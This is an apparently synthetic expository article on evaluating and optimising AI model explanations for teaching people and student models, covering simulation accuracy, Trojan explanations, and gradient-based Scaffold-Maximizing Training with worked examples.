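# Teaching with model explanations: how explanations are optimised so that people learn from them

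## Explanations, learners and what is being taught

An explanation of an AI model's output is extra information about why the model gave that output. Teaching with model explanations means using this information to improve what a person can do after the explanation is gone. The subject combines explainable AI and education research. Explainable AI researchers build methods that show what a model responds to, and they have often judged the results by eye or by whether people decide better while they can see an explanation. Education researchers care more about what learners retain once help stops. Applying their standard to AI means giving someone explanations to study, taking them away, and then testing the person on new cases (an *unaided test*).

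The *teacher model* is the AI model whose outputs need explaining. The *explainer* is whatever produces the explanations, and it may be a separate program. A *learner* is a person who studies the explanations and takes the test, and a *student model* is a machine that does the same. Most attempts to improve explanations have used student models, partly because they can be trained on far more examples than people can study. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that they could train student models on thousands of examples, whereas an earlier study with human students used 16 or 32. An explanation that helps a student model may not help a learner, so it matters which of them took the test.

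Pruthi and colleagues reprint a film review whose writer reports that newspaper critics found the film "unfunny and dreadfully boring", says the critics are mistaken, and recommends it. A classifier given this review outputs one word, positive or negative. People who annotated the review highlighted "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see" as the reasons for its label. An explainer can compute highlights like these from a model. The result is an *attribution*, which scores the parts of an input (words, or regions of an image) by how much they mattered to the output. An explainer could also pick out other reviews that show what the model relies on, or write a sentence saying that the reviewer quotes the critics only to disagree with them.

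Different attribution methods often give very different explanations. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of words that each of seven popular methods selected in a sentiment task. All but one of the 21 pairs of methods overlapped by 30% or less, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. We can't tell which method to prefer by looking at the highlights, and this is much of the appeal of asking what somebody learned from them.

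### Predicting the model and doing the task

Suppose the classifier has learned little more than to count gloomy words. It finds "unfunny", "boring" and "disappointment" in the review above and labels the review negative. A learner who has understood this classifier should expect it to label similar reviews negative, even though someone who understands film reviews should label them positive.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) expresses the difference with a function f, which maps each input x to its true answer, and a function g, which maps x to the model's answer. The model is wrong wherever f(x) ≠ g(x). *Simulation accuracy* is the share of new cases on which a learner or student model predicts g(x), and *task accuracy* is the share on which it gives f(x), regardless of g(x). Doctors and judges mostly want to know f. An auditor who checks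 a lending model against the law wants to know g, including its mistakes, and a rejected loan applicant may want to know where f and g differ.

Learners with the same high simulation accuracy can differ considerably in task accuracy. With two possible answers, if the model is right on a share a of cases and the learner correctly predicts its answer on a share s, the learner's task accuracy lies between |s + a − 1| and 1 − |s − a|. For example, if the model is right 86% of the time and the learner predicts it 90% of the time, the learner could be right on anywhere from 76% to 96% of cases. The learner scores 96% if they depart from the model only where it is wrong, and 76% if they depart from it only where it is right.

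Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation alone can't show a person where the model errs. Explainers usually derive explanations from g, and the argument assumes that g already gives the best answer it can, so the explanation holds no further information about f. That information has to come from the person. For example, a radiologist needs to know where the prostate lies to notice that a model has highlighted the wrong place. However, the main argument covers a person with fixed understanding looking at a single case, so it doesn't rule out learning over many cases. A complete novice who learns to imitate a model that is right 86% of the time has learned a fair amount of the task.

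Tasks also differ in how much there is to teach about them. People set the standard for judging film reviews, so a learner can gain little there except knowledge of the model. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) uses a task that people do badly: telling genuine hotel reviews from ones by writers who had only imagined their stay. A simple model based on which words occur got 86% right, but its reasons were hard to absorb. It treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. This makes some sense given that people inventing a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name particular places, but the highlights did not include that explanation. In a small interview study, all 12 participants who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the highlighted words counted, and seven of them resorted to memorising words or matching patterns.

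### Help on the screen and help that has gone

Most explanations of AI outputs have served as decision aids, which people see while they are deciding. People who keep seeing good explanations may not gradually learn from them.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each nutrition concept came up three times, first as a pre-test, then with help, then without help. Each person's score was the share of the possible improvement over the pre-test that they achieved. In the first experiment, with 251 participants, a simulated AI gave a recommendation and an explanation. People scored 0.34 with this help, against 0.17 on concepts where they were told only whether their answer was correct. On the later question, without help, the scores were 0.21 and 0.19, a difference well within chance,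 which suggests that people learned almost nothing from the AI.

The researchers then had people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, expecting this to make them think harder, but it still produced no detectable learning. People did learn when the AI gave no recommendation and only an explanation, such as the statement that avocados are a significant source of fat, so that they had to work out the answer. They scored 0.42 against 0.16 with the help present and 0.34 against 0.14 afterwards, and a repeat with new participants gave the same pattern. The simulated AI was never wrong, though, and "afterwards" means later in the same short session. The explanations were also facts about food, not about how a model works, so this is evidence about teaching the task and not about teaching g.

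Lai and colleagues found a similar gap with hotel reviews. After a short tutorial built from the model's patterns, people judged about 60% of new reviews correctly on their own. People who had taken the tutorial reached about 70%, but only while coloured highlights on the screen showed them which words pointed to deception and which to honesty. Asking people whether they have learned is also a poor substitute for testing them. Ninety per cent of those who took the most elaborate tutorial called it useful, yet their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who had no tutorial. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) warn that people can feel they understand without having learned.

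Help can even leave people worse off. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some participants a chatbot for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, participants who had been given the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. This last comparison is only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned to ask for answers or hints. It fits with a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse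 on a later exam, and a version that gave hints largely avoided the harm. Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a correlation in the same direction in two studies of problem-solving games. People tended to play better later if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had supplied the next move. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also lists an experiment by Karny and colleagues that did not find this harm: the aid helped while it was available and made no detectable difference afterwards.

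### Scaffolding

Education researchers use the word *scaffolding* for help that is meant to be temporary. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) used it in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid that they could not yet build alone. The tutor takes care of the parts of a task that are beyond the child, who can then concentrate on the rest and finish something "beyond his unassisted efforts". Stone (1998) explains in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* that the child was also meant to understand how to build the pyramid, and so to need less help the next time.

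Stone lists six kinds of help from the 1976 paper: catching the child's interest, reducing the number of choices, keeping the goal in view, highlighting the critical features of the task, limiting frustration, and demonstrating an ideal solution. A follow-up experiment by Wood and others in 1978 tested the timing of help. The tutor adjusted how explicit the help was based on how the child had managed the previous piece. Children taught this way later did better alone than children whose help followed a fixed pattern. Each group had only eight children, and nobody had measured what they could do beforehand.

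The gradual removal of support later became known as *fading*. Researchers disagree about whether scaffolding has to include it. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, insists that it does, and criticises much educational software for offering "scaffolds-for-performance", which pupils must keep using to keep performing. He doesn't think permanent support is bad, since nobody expects people to learn to do without stairs, and scientists don't practise working without their software. He thinks the case for fading depends on how likely the support is to disappear and how much effort it takes to learn to manage without it.

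Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, applied the term *scaffolding* to model explanations. In their set-up, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs together with explanations, then has to predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations. The explanations are the scaffold, and they are good if the student predicts well once they are gone. Attribution also resembles scaffolding in that it roughly amounts to highlighting the critical features of a task. The analogy is limited, because a parent watches one child and withdraws help gradually, whereas the student model gets explanations throughout training and then loses them all at once. Removing the explanations at test time does prevent *leakage*, in which an explanation gives away the answer to the current case but conveys nothing that applies to later ones.

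### Usefulness, faithfulness and plausibility

*Teaching usefulness* is how much better people score on an unaided test after learning with explanations than after learning without them. The comparison is needed because anyone who sees a few hundred reviews with the model's predictions will learn something about the model, even without explanations.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the teacher model's output. For the classifier that counts gloomy words, a faithful attribution would highlight "unfunny" and "boring".

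*Plausibility* is how convincing or human-like an explanation looks to people. Fernandes and colleagues measured it for film reviews by comparing an explainer's highlights with ones that people had made. For images, they asked three volunteers to rank explanations by how closely each matched how the volunteers would explain a similar decision.

### Some machinery

Optimising explanations means adjusting the explainer automatically until students learn more. The standard tool for automatic adjustment is *gradient descent*. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss function L(θ) measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the other way,

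θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step, and then does the same again many times over. An explainer can have parameters as well, and the same procedure can tune them as long as small changes in the explanation make small, computable changes in the loss. Scores on words meet this condition. Written sentences do not, at least not directly, because a word cannot change by one per cent.

*Reinforcement learning* offers a way round that. A model produces a complete output, such as a written explanation, and a scoring rule gives it a numerical reward. Training then makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. Nobody has to write an example answer or work out how each word affected the score. But training will favour anything that earns reward, including tricks the designer never thought of.

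*Attention* is how a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, combines information from different words. For each word the network computes a list of numbers called a query, and compares it with a similar list, a key, for every word in the text. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. In matrix form,

A = softmax(QKᵀ),

where Q holds the queries and K the keys. The network then mixes information from the words in those proportions. Many units called heads do this side by side, each with its own weights; the small text model that Fernandes and colleagues used has 48. A set of weights over words looks just like a set of highlights, so researchers often use attention as an attribution, although others doubt that it is faithful.

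*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one set of such weights, Q, is from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)].

(Q here is a set of weights, not the queries above.) The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q puts too little weight on items that P gives weight to. Suppose an explanation splits its weight equally between the two highlighted phrases in the film review, while a student model puts 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Pruthi and colleagues use the explanation as P and the student model's attention as Q. They add the divergence to the student's loss, so each step of gradient descent also moves the student's attention towards the highlighted words.

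## Measuring how much an explanation teaches

The unaided test becomes a measurement once we specify who studies what, who they are compared with and what counts as a right answer. Pruthi and colleagues specified all three so that a computer can run the test without human participants.

### The student-teacher protocol

The procedure starts with a teacher model f_T (the g of the previous section) and n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, such as film reviews. The teacher model labels each input, giving ŷᵢ = f_T(xᵢ), and an explainer adds an explanation eᵢ of that label. Two copies of the same student model then learn from this material. One copy trains on the inputs and labels alone, and the other also gets the explanations. Finally, both copies label new inputs, with no explanations for either, and the researchers count how often each agrees with the teacher model:

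A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[ 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)} ].

The term in the brackets is 1 when the student and the teacher model agree and 0 when they don't. E_x is the average over the test inputs, so A is the simulation accuracy. The difference between the two copies' scores measures how much the explanations teach.

Suppose the teacher model is the classifier that counts gloomy words, and there are ten new reviews. Three of them recommend a film but quote gloomy critics, so the teacher model wrongly labels them negative. It labels the other seven correctly. The student that saw only labels has learned to judge ordinary sentiment. It labels the three reviews positive and makes a mistake on one of the other seven, so it agrees with the teacher model on six reviews out of ten, and A = 0.6. The student that also saw highlights on "boring" and "unfunny" has learned to count gloomy words. It labels the three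 reviews negative and makes the same mistake as the first student on one of the other seven, so A = 0.9, and the explanations raise A by 0.3.

This number is specific to one student and one value of n, so Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student and several training set sizes.

### Keeping explanations out of the test

Suppose an explainer highlights the first word of a review whenever the teacher model's label is positive, and the second word whenever it is negative. Anyone who spots the pattern and can see the highlights during the test will predict the teacher model's labels perfectly without reading the review. Without the highlights, they know no more than the labels alone would have taught them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a *Trojan explanation* because it carries information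 in a form its readers don't expect.

A Trojan can arise without anyone planning it. Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which one component selects some words and a second component predicts the label from those words only. Training can easily turn the selection into a code, since a code helps the second component as much as a sensible choice of words does. To look for such a code, they gave a separate classifier the positions of the selected words but not the words themselves. On film reviews, it recovered one system's decisions 69% of the time and another's 54%, against 50% for guessing. The positions carried some information about the decisions, though this doesn't prove that the systems used it.

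Pruthi and colleagues built a Trojan by highlighting the first tenth of the words in reviews labelled positive and the next tenth in those labelled negative. They gave these highlights to a student based on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. After 1,000 reviews, the student correctly predicted the teacher model's label 82.8% of the time with the highlights and 91.5% without them.

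Some recent work still provides explanations during the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) supplies them for unseen cases, arguing that highlighted input words contain no additional information. Jacovi and Goldberg's experiment casts doubt on this, because the choice of words to highlight can reveal the label. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) also let their student translation models keep the attributions during the test. They computed these from the finished translation, so the student gets hints about the sentence it has to produce. They therefore use the scores only to compare attribution methods with each other.

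Even when explanations are removed from the test, they can still raise a student's score without teaching it how the teacher model works. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used large language models as students. These models read examples and explanations in a prompt, then predicted new cases without explanations. Researchers sometimes replace class names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class_0" so that such a student can't simply solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explainer that gave only the original name of the predicted class, and it beat every real method they tried. Knowing that Class_0 means "surgeon" helps with every later case, but it doesn't show how the teacher model recognises surgeons.

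The score can also be gamed if explanations can take any form, because an explanation could contain all the teacher model's parameters and the student could copy them to score 100%. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues allow only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and use students built differently from the teacher model, so that copied parameters would not fit. The restriction on format probably matters more for teaching people, because two differently built networks could still share a code that no person can understand.

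### How a student model absorbs an explanation

A person can look at a highlight and think about it, but a student model needs a rule for using it. Pruthi and colleagues tried two. *Attention regularisation* is the KL penalty from the previous section. It compares the student's attention α_student with weights α_exp that are equal on every highlighted word and almost zero elsewhere:

L = Σᵢ [ −log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + λ KL(α_exp ‖ α_student) ].

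The first term rewards correct labels, and λ sets how much the highlights count. BERT has many attention heads, so the researchers average over all the heads in its last layer.

*Multitask learning* makes the student predict the highlights as well as the label:

L = −Σᵢ [ log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ; φ, θ) ].

The two jobs share the parameters θ, but only the highlighting job uses φ. Learning which words the explainer would mark can therefore improve the parameters that produce the label. This works even for a student that has no attention mechanism.

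To check that students could learn from explanations at all, the researchers began with some that ought to be good: passages that people had highlighted in film reviews as reasons for their verdicts. People supplied the labels too, so in this experiment people were the teacher. The BERT student's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training reviews | Labels only | With highlights, multitask learning | With highlights, attention regularisation |
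|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

With attention regularisation, 600 highlighted reviews improved the student slightly more than 1,200 reviews without highlights. When the researchers randomly deleted some of the human highlights, the student generally did worse the more they deleted (a correlation of −0.72). So the score does reflect the quality of the explanations, at least when quality is varied in this crude way.

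The benefit of explanations shrinks as the student model sees more examples. In a question-answering task, the explanations linked phrases in the question to the phrases in a passage that refer to the same thing. Links from a teacher model raised the student's score by 7.9 points after 250 examples and by 2.9 points after 4,000. After 16,000 examples the benefit was gone. With enough labelled examples, a model can apparently learn the same information without the explanations. People rarely get to study thousands of labelled cases, so they have more to gain from a good explanation, if they can use it.

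### Which attributions taught best

For the main comparison, the teacher model was a BERT classifier that classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Each attribution method marked the 10% of words it scored highest. LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. Gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation, and integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer conductance does something similar for units inside the network. The table gives simulation accuracy, in per cent, after 2,000 reviews with attention regularisation. The BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions.

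| Explanation | BERT-base student | BERT-large student | BiLSTM student with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 93.0 | 82.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 93.1 | 83.7 |
| Gradient norm | 92.4 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 94.1 | 85.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 94.4 | 85.5 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 95.4 | 84.6 |

Attention also did well without attention regularisation, which suits it. It came first when the BERT students used multitask learning, and a plain BiLSTM, which has no attention mechanism, scored best with it after 8,000 reviews. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found attention among the most useful attributions, though their students kept the attributions during the test.

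After 4,000 reviews, the plain BiLSTM scored 71.1% with labels alone, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.4% with the Trojan and 78.1% with attention. Most of attention's apparent benefit here could have come from training on a second task, whatever information the highlights contained, so it is safer to compare explanations with random highlights than with no highlights.

The ranking depends partly on the student. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. When only the size and training settings of one type of student changed, τ averaged 0.95. Across all combinations of student and learning rule, it averaged 0.52, which means (ignoring ties) that two set-ups agreed on about three pairs in four. Between BERT-large and the plain BiLSTM, both with multitask learning, τ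 was 0.28. Attention's place near the top looks fairly secure, but I wouldn't rely much on the order further down.

Large language models are difficult to use as students because they have already learned so much. Half of the test cases that Poché and colleagues used were ones the teacher model got wrong, so a student that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, language models given only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the teacher model's errors. Explanations usually improved these scores only a little. The students had at most 15 billion parameters, and stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

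Stronger predictors might be misled more by bad explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict what the first models would do if the input changed. The explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

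Even a real gain in simulation accuracy may not come from learning about the teacher model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, showed a language model the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B had produced for one question about a passage. This improved the model's predictions of Llama's answer to another question about the same passage by 24.0 percentage points. When the model used Llama's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the improvement still averaged 18.2 points. So roughly three quarters of the benefit seems to have come from learning about the passage, and the rest from learning about Llama.

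### The measure used with people

A separate line of research began with people. Michie had proposed the name *ultra-strong machine learning* for systems that can teach people what they have learned, and so improve human performance. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express the improvement as

E_ex = C_ex − C.

C is the average accuracy on new cases of people who studied examples by themselves, and C_ex is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation of what a machine learned from those examples. An explanation is beneficial if E_ex, which is C_ex minus C, is above zero, and harmful if it is below. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) specify that researchers should randomly assign people to the two groups and remove the study material before the test. They also allow scores other than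 accuracy, such as how informative a test a person chooses when looking for a fault in a circuit. Several later trials use this measure.

The measure of Ai and colleagues resembles the student-teacher protocol but uses task accuracy instead of simulation accuracy. The two can give opposite results, as the ten made-up reviews show. The student without explanations agreed with the teacher model on six reviews but gave the true answer on nine, because it read the three tricky ones correctly. The student with explanations agreed with the teacher model on nine and gave the true answer on six. If the students were two groups of people, the same highlights would score +0.3 in simulation accuracy and −0.3 by the measure of Ai and colleagues, who would call them harmful.

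The two targets are the same when the teacher model is always right. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues did not have to choose between them because they worked with small board games, where a program can learn exact rules for winning.

### Early tests on people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's ability to predict a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 usable answers from 39 tests. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from a table of personal details whether somebody earned more than $50,000. The study tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME and a "prototype" method that shows a similar known case.

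In the *forward* test, each person studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. The model was right on half of the inputs, so nobody could do well just by giving the true answer. In the *counterfactual* test, people saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicted what the model would output for an edited version of the input. They could still see the explanation while predicting, so the test did not measure how well they could predict without it.

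None of the five methods had a statistically significant effect in the forward test. The estimated changes in accuracy ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 percentage points, with margins of error of roughly 9 to 12 points. The prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (±8.6), and LIME raised accuracy on the income task, with both kinds of test pooled, by 11.3 points (±8.8). These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. People's ratings of the explanations did not detectably predict whether they would answer correctly.

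Pruthi and colleagues tried a similar test with 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 film reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher model's outputs on 20 more. People averaged 68% after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after seeing attention and 75% after seeing random words. None of the differences was significant, so the results are little evidence that random highlights teach best. They also give no support to the idea that attention's success with student models carries over to people.

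Studies of this size were too small to detect modest effects. Attention improved the BERT students by about two points. Detecting a two-point difference with 80% probability, between two groups of people who are right about 65% of the time, would take roughly 9,000 independent answers per group. Hase and Bansal had about 200 answers for each method in each kind of test. Measuring the same person repeatedly reduces the number needed somewhat, but not to anywhere near 200. The short study phase also limits how large the effect can be. Sixteen reviews contain few of the words that a classifier relies on, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time of the test.

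A larger experiment, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), did find effects. It tested 1,150 people on image classifiers, with 30 in each condition. Each person studied only five images before predicting the classifier's output on seven new ones. Some attribution methods significantly improved people's predictions, while deliberately uninformative explanations made them worse.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more to learn from. The 173 participants, about 25 per group, tried to predict the outputs of classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews to limit how much they had to remember. They could also edit a review and see how the classifier's confidence changed, which gave them predictions for about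 225 different texts. Still, none of the explanations significantly improved simulation accuracy. For a BERT classifier, accuracy was 57.1% without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them.

The editing task gave a different result. Participants had to reword test reviews to make the classifier less confident in its original label, without changing the experience described. People who had trained without explanations changed the BERT classifier's label on 12% of test reviews. Another group had seen highlights and a list of telltale words, both taken from a simple linear model that imitated BERT. They changed the label on 32%, even though they could no longer see the highlights or the list. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn that certain words push a classifier towards one label or the other without learning how it combines them into a decision. Simulation accuracy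 barely reflects this partial knowledge.

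## Optimising explanations through a student network

Pruthi and colleagues can show which of several explainers teaches a student model best, but not how to build a better one. Fernandes and colleagues developed *Scaffold-Maximizing Training* (SMaT), which uses gradient descent to adjust an explainer so that a student trained on its explanations can better predict the teacher model's outputs when the explanations are no longer available. All the students are neural networks, and people only judged the finished explanations.

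### Two forerunners

Two years earlier, Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had trained an explainer together with a machine reader. The explainer picks a few words from a text. The reader, a deliberately simple model, receives only those words and predicts the classifier's output. Gradient descent trains both to make these predictions correct, but that goal doesn't prevent them from developing a code like the Trojans of the previous section. Fernandes and colleagues, including Treviso and Martins, report that such explainers sometimes signalled the label by picking only punctuation marks or stopwords (very common words such as "the"). Treviso and Martins therefore banned stopwords and hid the classifier's output from the explainer most of the time, so that it had less information to leak.

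They then replaced the machine reader with two people, who each saw the selected words from 200 texts per task. On film reviews, people recovered the classifier's output 96.75% of the time from an average of 2.7 words, compared with 89.25% from the five words that got the most attention. The other task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The machine reader recovered the classifier's output 93.5% of the time, but people did so only 58% of the time, their lowest rate with any explainer for that classifier. Even with stopwords banned, the explainer had selected words that helped the machine reader much more than they helped people. The readers could see the words throughout, so neither result measures learning.

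*Teaching with Commentaries* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2020) uses mathematics similar to SMaT's. A *commentary* is extra information that accompanies training data, such as a weight for each example or a mask over part of an image. Gradient descent tunes the commentary so that a student trained with it does better on held-out data. In one experiment, students had to recognise 200 species of bird. Each species appeared against one kind of scenery in training and another in the test, so a student that had learned the scenery would fail. The learned masks mostly picked out the bird, and they raised test accuracy from 25.8% to 30.5%. However, commentaries don't explain a model. Students in the bird experiment had to predict the true species rather than a model's output, and they kept their masks during the test.

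### The two-level problem

SMaT starts from the student-teacher protocol, with a teacher model f_T, a student f_S with parameters θ, and an explainer E_T that now has parameters φ of its own. The student also gets a small explainer, E_S with parameters ψ, which reads an attribution off the student's attention. Its loss on an input x is

L_student = L_sim( f_S(x; θ), f_T(x) ) + β L_expl( E_S(x; θ, ψ), E_T(x; φ) ).

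This has the same form as attention regularisation. L_sim compares the outputs, L_expl is again a KL divergence between attributions, and β corresponds to λ.

Training the student means finding the θ and ψ that make this loss small on the training inputs:

θ*(φ), ψ*(φ) = argmin over θ, ψ of E_{x ∼ train}[ L_student ].

This is the *inner problem*. Its solution depends on φ, because a different explainer would have produced a different student. The *outer problem* is to choose the explainer whose student does best on held-out inputs:

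φ* = argmin over φ of E_{x ∼ held-out}[ L_sim( f_S(x; θ*(φ)), f_T(x) ) ].

The outer loss has no explanation term, so it corresponds to an unaided test and does not reward leakage. The outer problem uses L_sim rather than simulation accuracy because accuracy stays constant until a prediction flips, and gradient descent can't optimise a measure like that.

Fernandes and colleagues call the held-out set D_test, which could suggest that they tuned the explainer on the inputs they later used for scoring. They probably didn't, because the example in their published code, *learning scaffold*, supplies a separate validation set. In both cases, SMaT requires the teacher model's outputs on more inputs than the student trains on. The 500 examples mentioned in the results below therefore include only the student's training data, not all the data used to optimise the explainer.

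SMaT never changes the teacher model, since the aim is to explain the behaviour of a model that already exists. Freezing the teacher also prevents training from improving the score by making the model so crude that anyone can predict it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a later paper on training language models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Such a model would be easy to explain and predict, but its rule is a bad way to decide what to refuse.

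### A gradient through the student

To improve φ, we need to know how the held-out loss would change if the explainer changed slightly. The explainer affects that loss only through what the student learns, so the calculation has to run backwards through the student's training.

The exact way to optimise explanations through a student is to train the student, store every step, and trace the held-out loss back through all of them. Raghu and colleagues did this for small students, over 500 or 1,500 training steps. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023), which re-examines commentaries, explains that the number of steps is limited because the whole computation has to stay in memory. Fernandes and colleagues use much larger students and trace the loss back through only a single step.

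Each round of SMaT goes as follows. The student takes one ordinary training step on the current explanations. It then takes a second, provisional step,

θ′ = θ − η_in ∇_θ L_student(θ, φ),

called a *pilot update*. The provisional student θ′ tries the held-out inputs, and the explainer moves in the direction that would have lowered its loss:

φ ← φ − η_out ∇_φ L_sim(θ′).

The method then discards the provisional step and continues the next round from θ. Fernandes and colleagues found training more stable with a pilot update. They also don't restart the student between rounds, so the student and the explainer are trained together.

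The gradient in the second formula comes from the chain rule:

∇_φ L_sim = −η_in · (∂²L_student / ∂φ ∂θ) · ∇_θ′ L_sim.

The last factor is the direction in which the student's weights would have to move to raise its held-out loss. The middle factor describes how a small change in the explainer would redirect the student's next step. It is a matrix with a row for each explainer parameter and a column for each student weight. Software can multiply it by the last factor without constructing the whole matrix, which makes the method practical.

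### A case worked by hand

This example uses the classifier that counts gloomy words, limited to two words, "boring" and "critics". The variable x₁ is 1 if a review contains "boring" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for "critics". The teacher model outputs x₁, where 1 means negative.

The student has one weight, w, the share of its attention on "boring", and its output is w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂. The explainer has one parameter, φ, the share of its highlighting on "boring". Both w and φ start at 0.5.

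Suppose that every training review contains both words. The teacher model outputs 1, and the student outputs w + (1 − w) = 1 for any w. The student is always right, so the labels can't teach it which word matters. With squared errors and β = 1, its whole loss comes from the explanation:

L_student = (w − φ)².

If η_in = 0.25, one step of training gives

w′ = w − 0.25 · 2(w − φ) = w − 0.5(w − φ),

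which moves the student's attention halfway towards the highlighting. So if φ goes up by a small amount, w′ goes up by half as much.

The held-out review contains "boring" but not "critics". The teacher model outputs 1 and the provisional student outputs w′, so the held-out loss is (1 − w′)². Its gradient with respect to φ is −2(1 − w′) · 0.5 = −(1 − w′). This is negative when w′ is below 1, so the explainer should highlight "boring" more. With η_out = 0.2, the update is φ ← φ + 0.2(1 − w′).

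| Round | w after the student's step | w′ after the pilot update | Held-out loss | φ after the explainer's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.181 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 0.618 | 0.651 | 0.122 | 0.755 |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.004 | 0.963 |

In the first round the student already matches the explainer, so w does not change, but the held-out review shows that φ is too low. In later rounds the explainer changes first and the student moves towards it. If the explainer had always split its highlighting evenly, w would have stayed at 0.5 and the held-out loss at 0.25.

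This example also shows that a single step can underestimate the effect of changing φ. A student trained to the end on fixed highlights would finish with w = φ, so any change in φ would carry over in full, but the one-step calculation gives half that effect. The estimate still has the right direction here, but that is not guaranteed with millions of weights. For their larger students, Raghu and colleagues started from an exact formula for how a fully trained student depends on φ, then kept only the first term of a series that approximates the computationally demanding part. This gives an estimate of the same form as SMaT's. They warn that a commentary learned this way, without following the student's whole training, may not help new students, although it did in their experiments.

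The warning also applies to SMaT, since Fernandes and colleagues report the scores of students that were trained alongside the explainer. A person who studies model explanations is more like a new student who sees them only after the explainer has been trained.

### Mixing attention heads

The explainer that Fernandes and colleagues tune is quite limited. To use a transformer's attention as an attribution, researchers have to combine its many heads. Earlier researchers averaged all the heads, averaged those in one layer, or used human highlights to pick the best one, whereas SMaT learns a weight for each head.

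For head h, the explainer takes the attention scores before the softmax and averages them over all the words doing the attending. This leaves a list s_h with one score for each word of the input. It then mixes the lists and applies softmax to the result:

E_T(x; φ) = softmax( Σ_h m_h s_h ),  m = sparsemax(φ).

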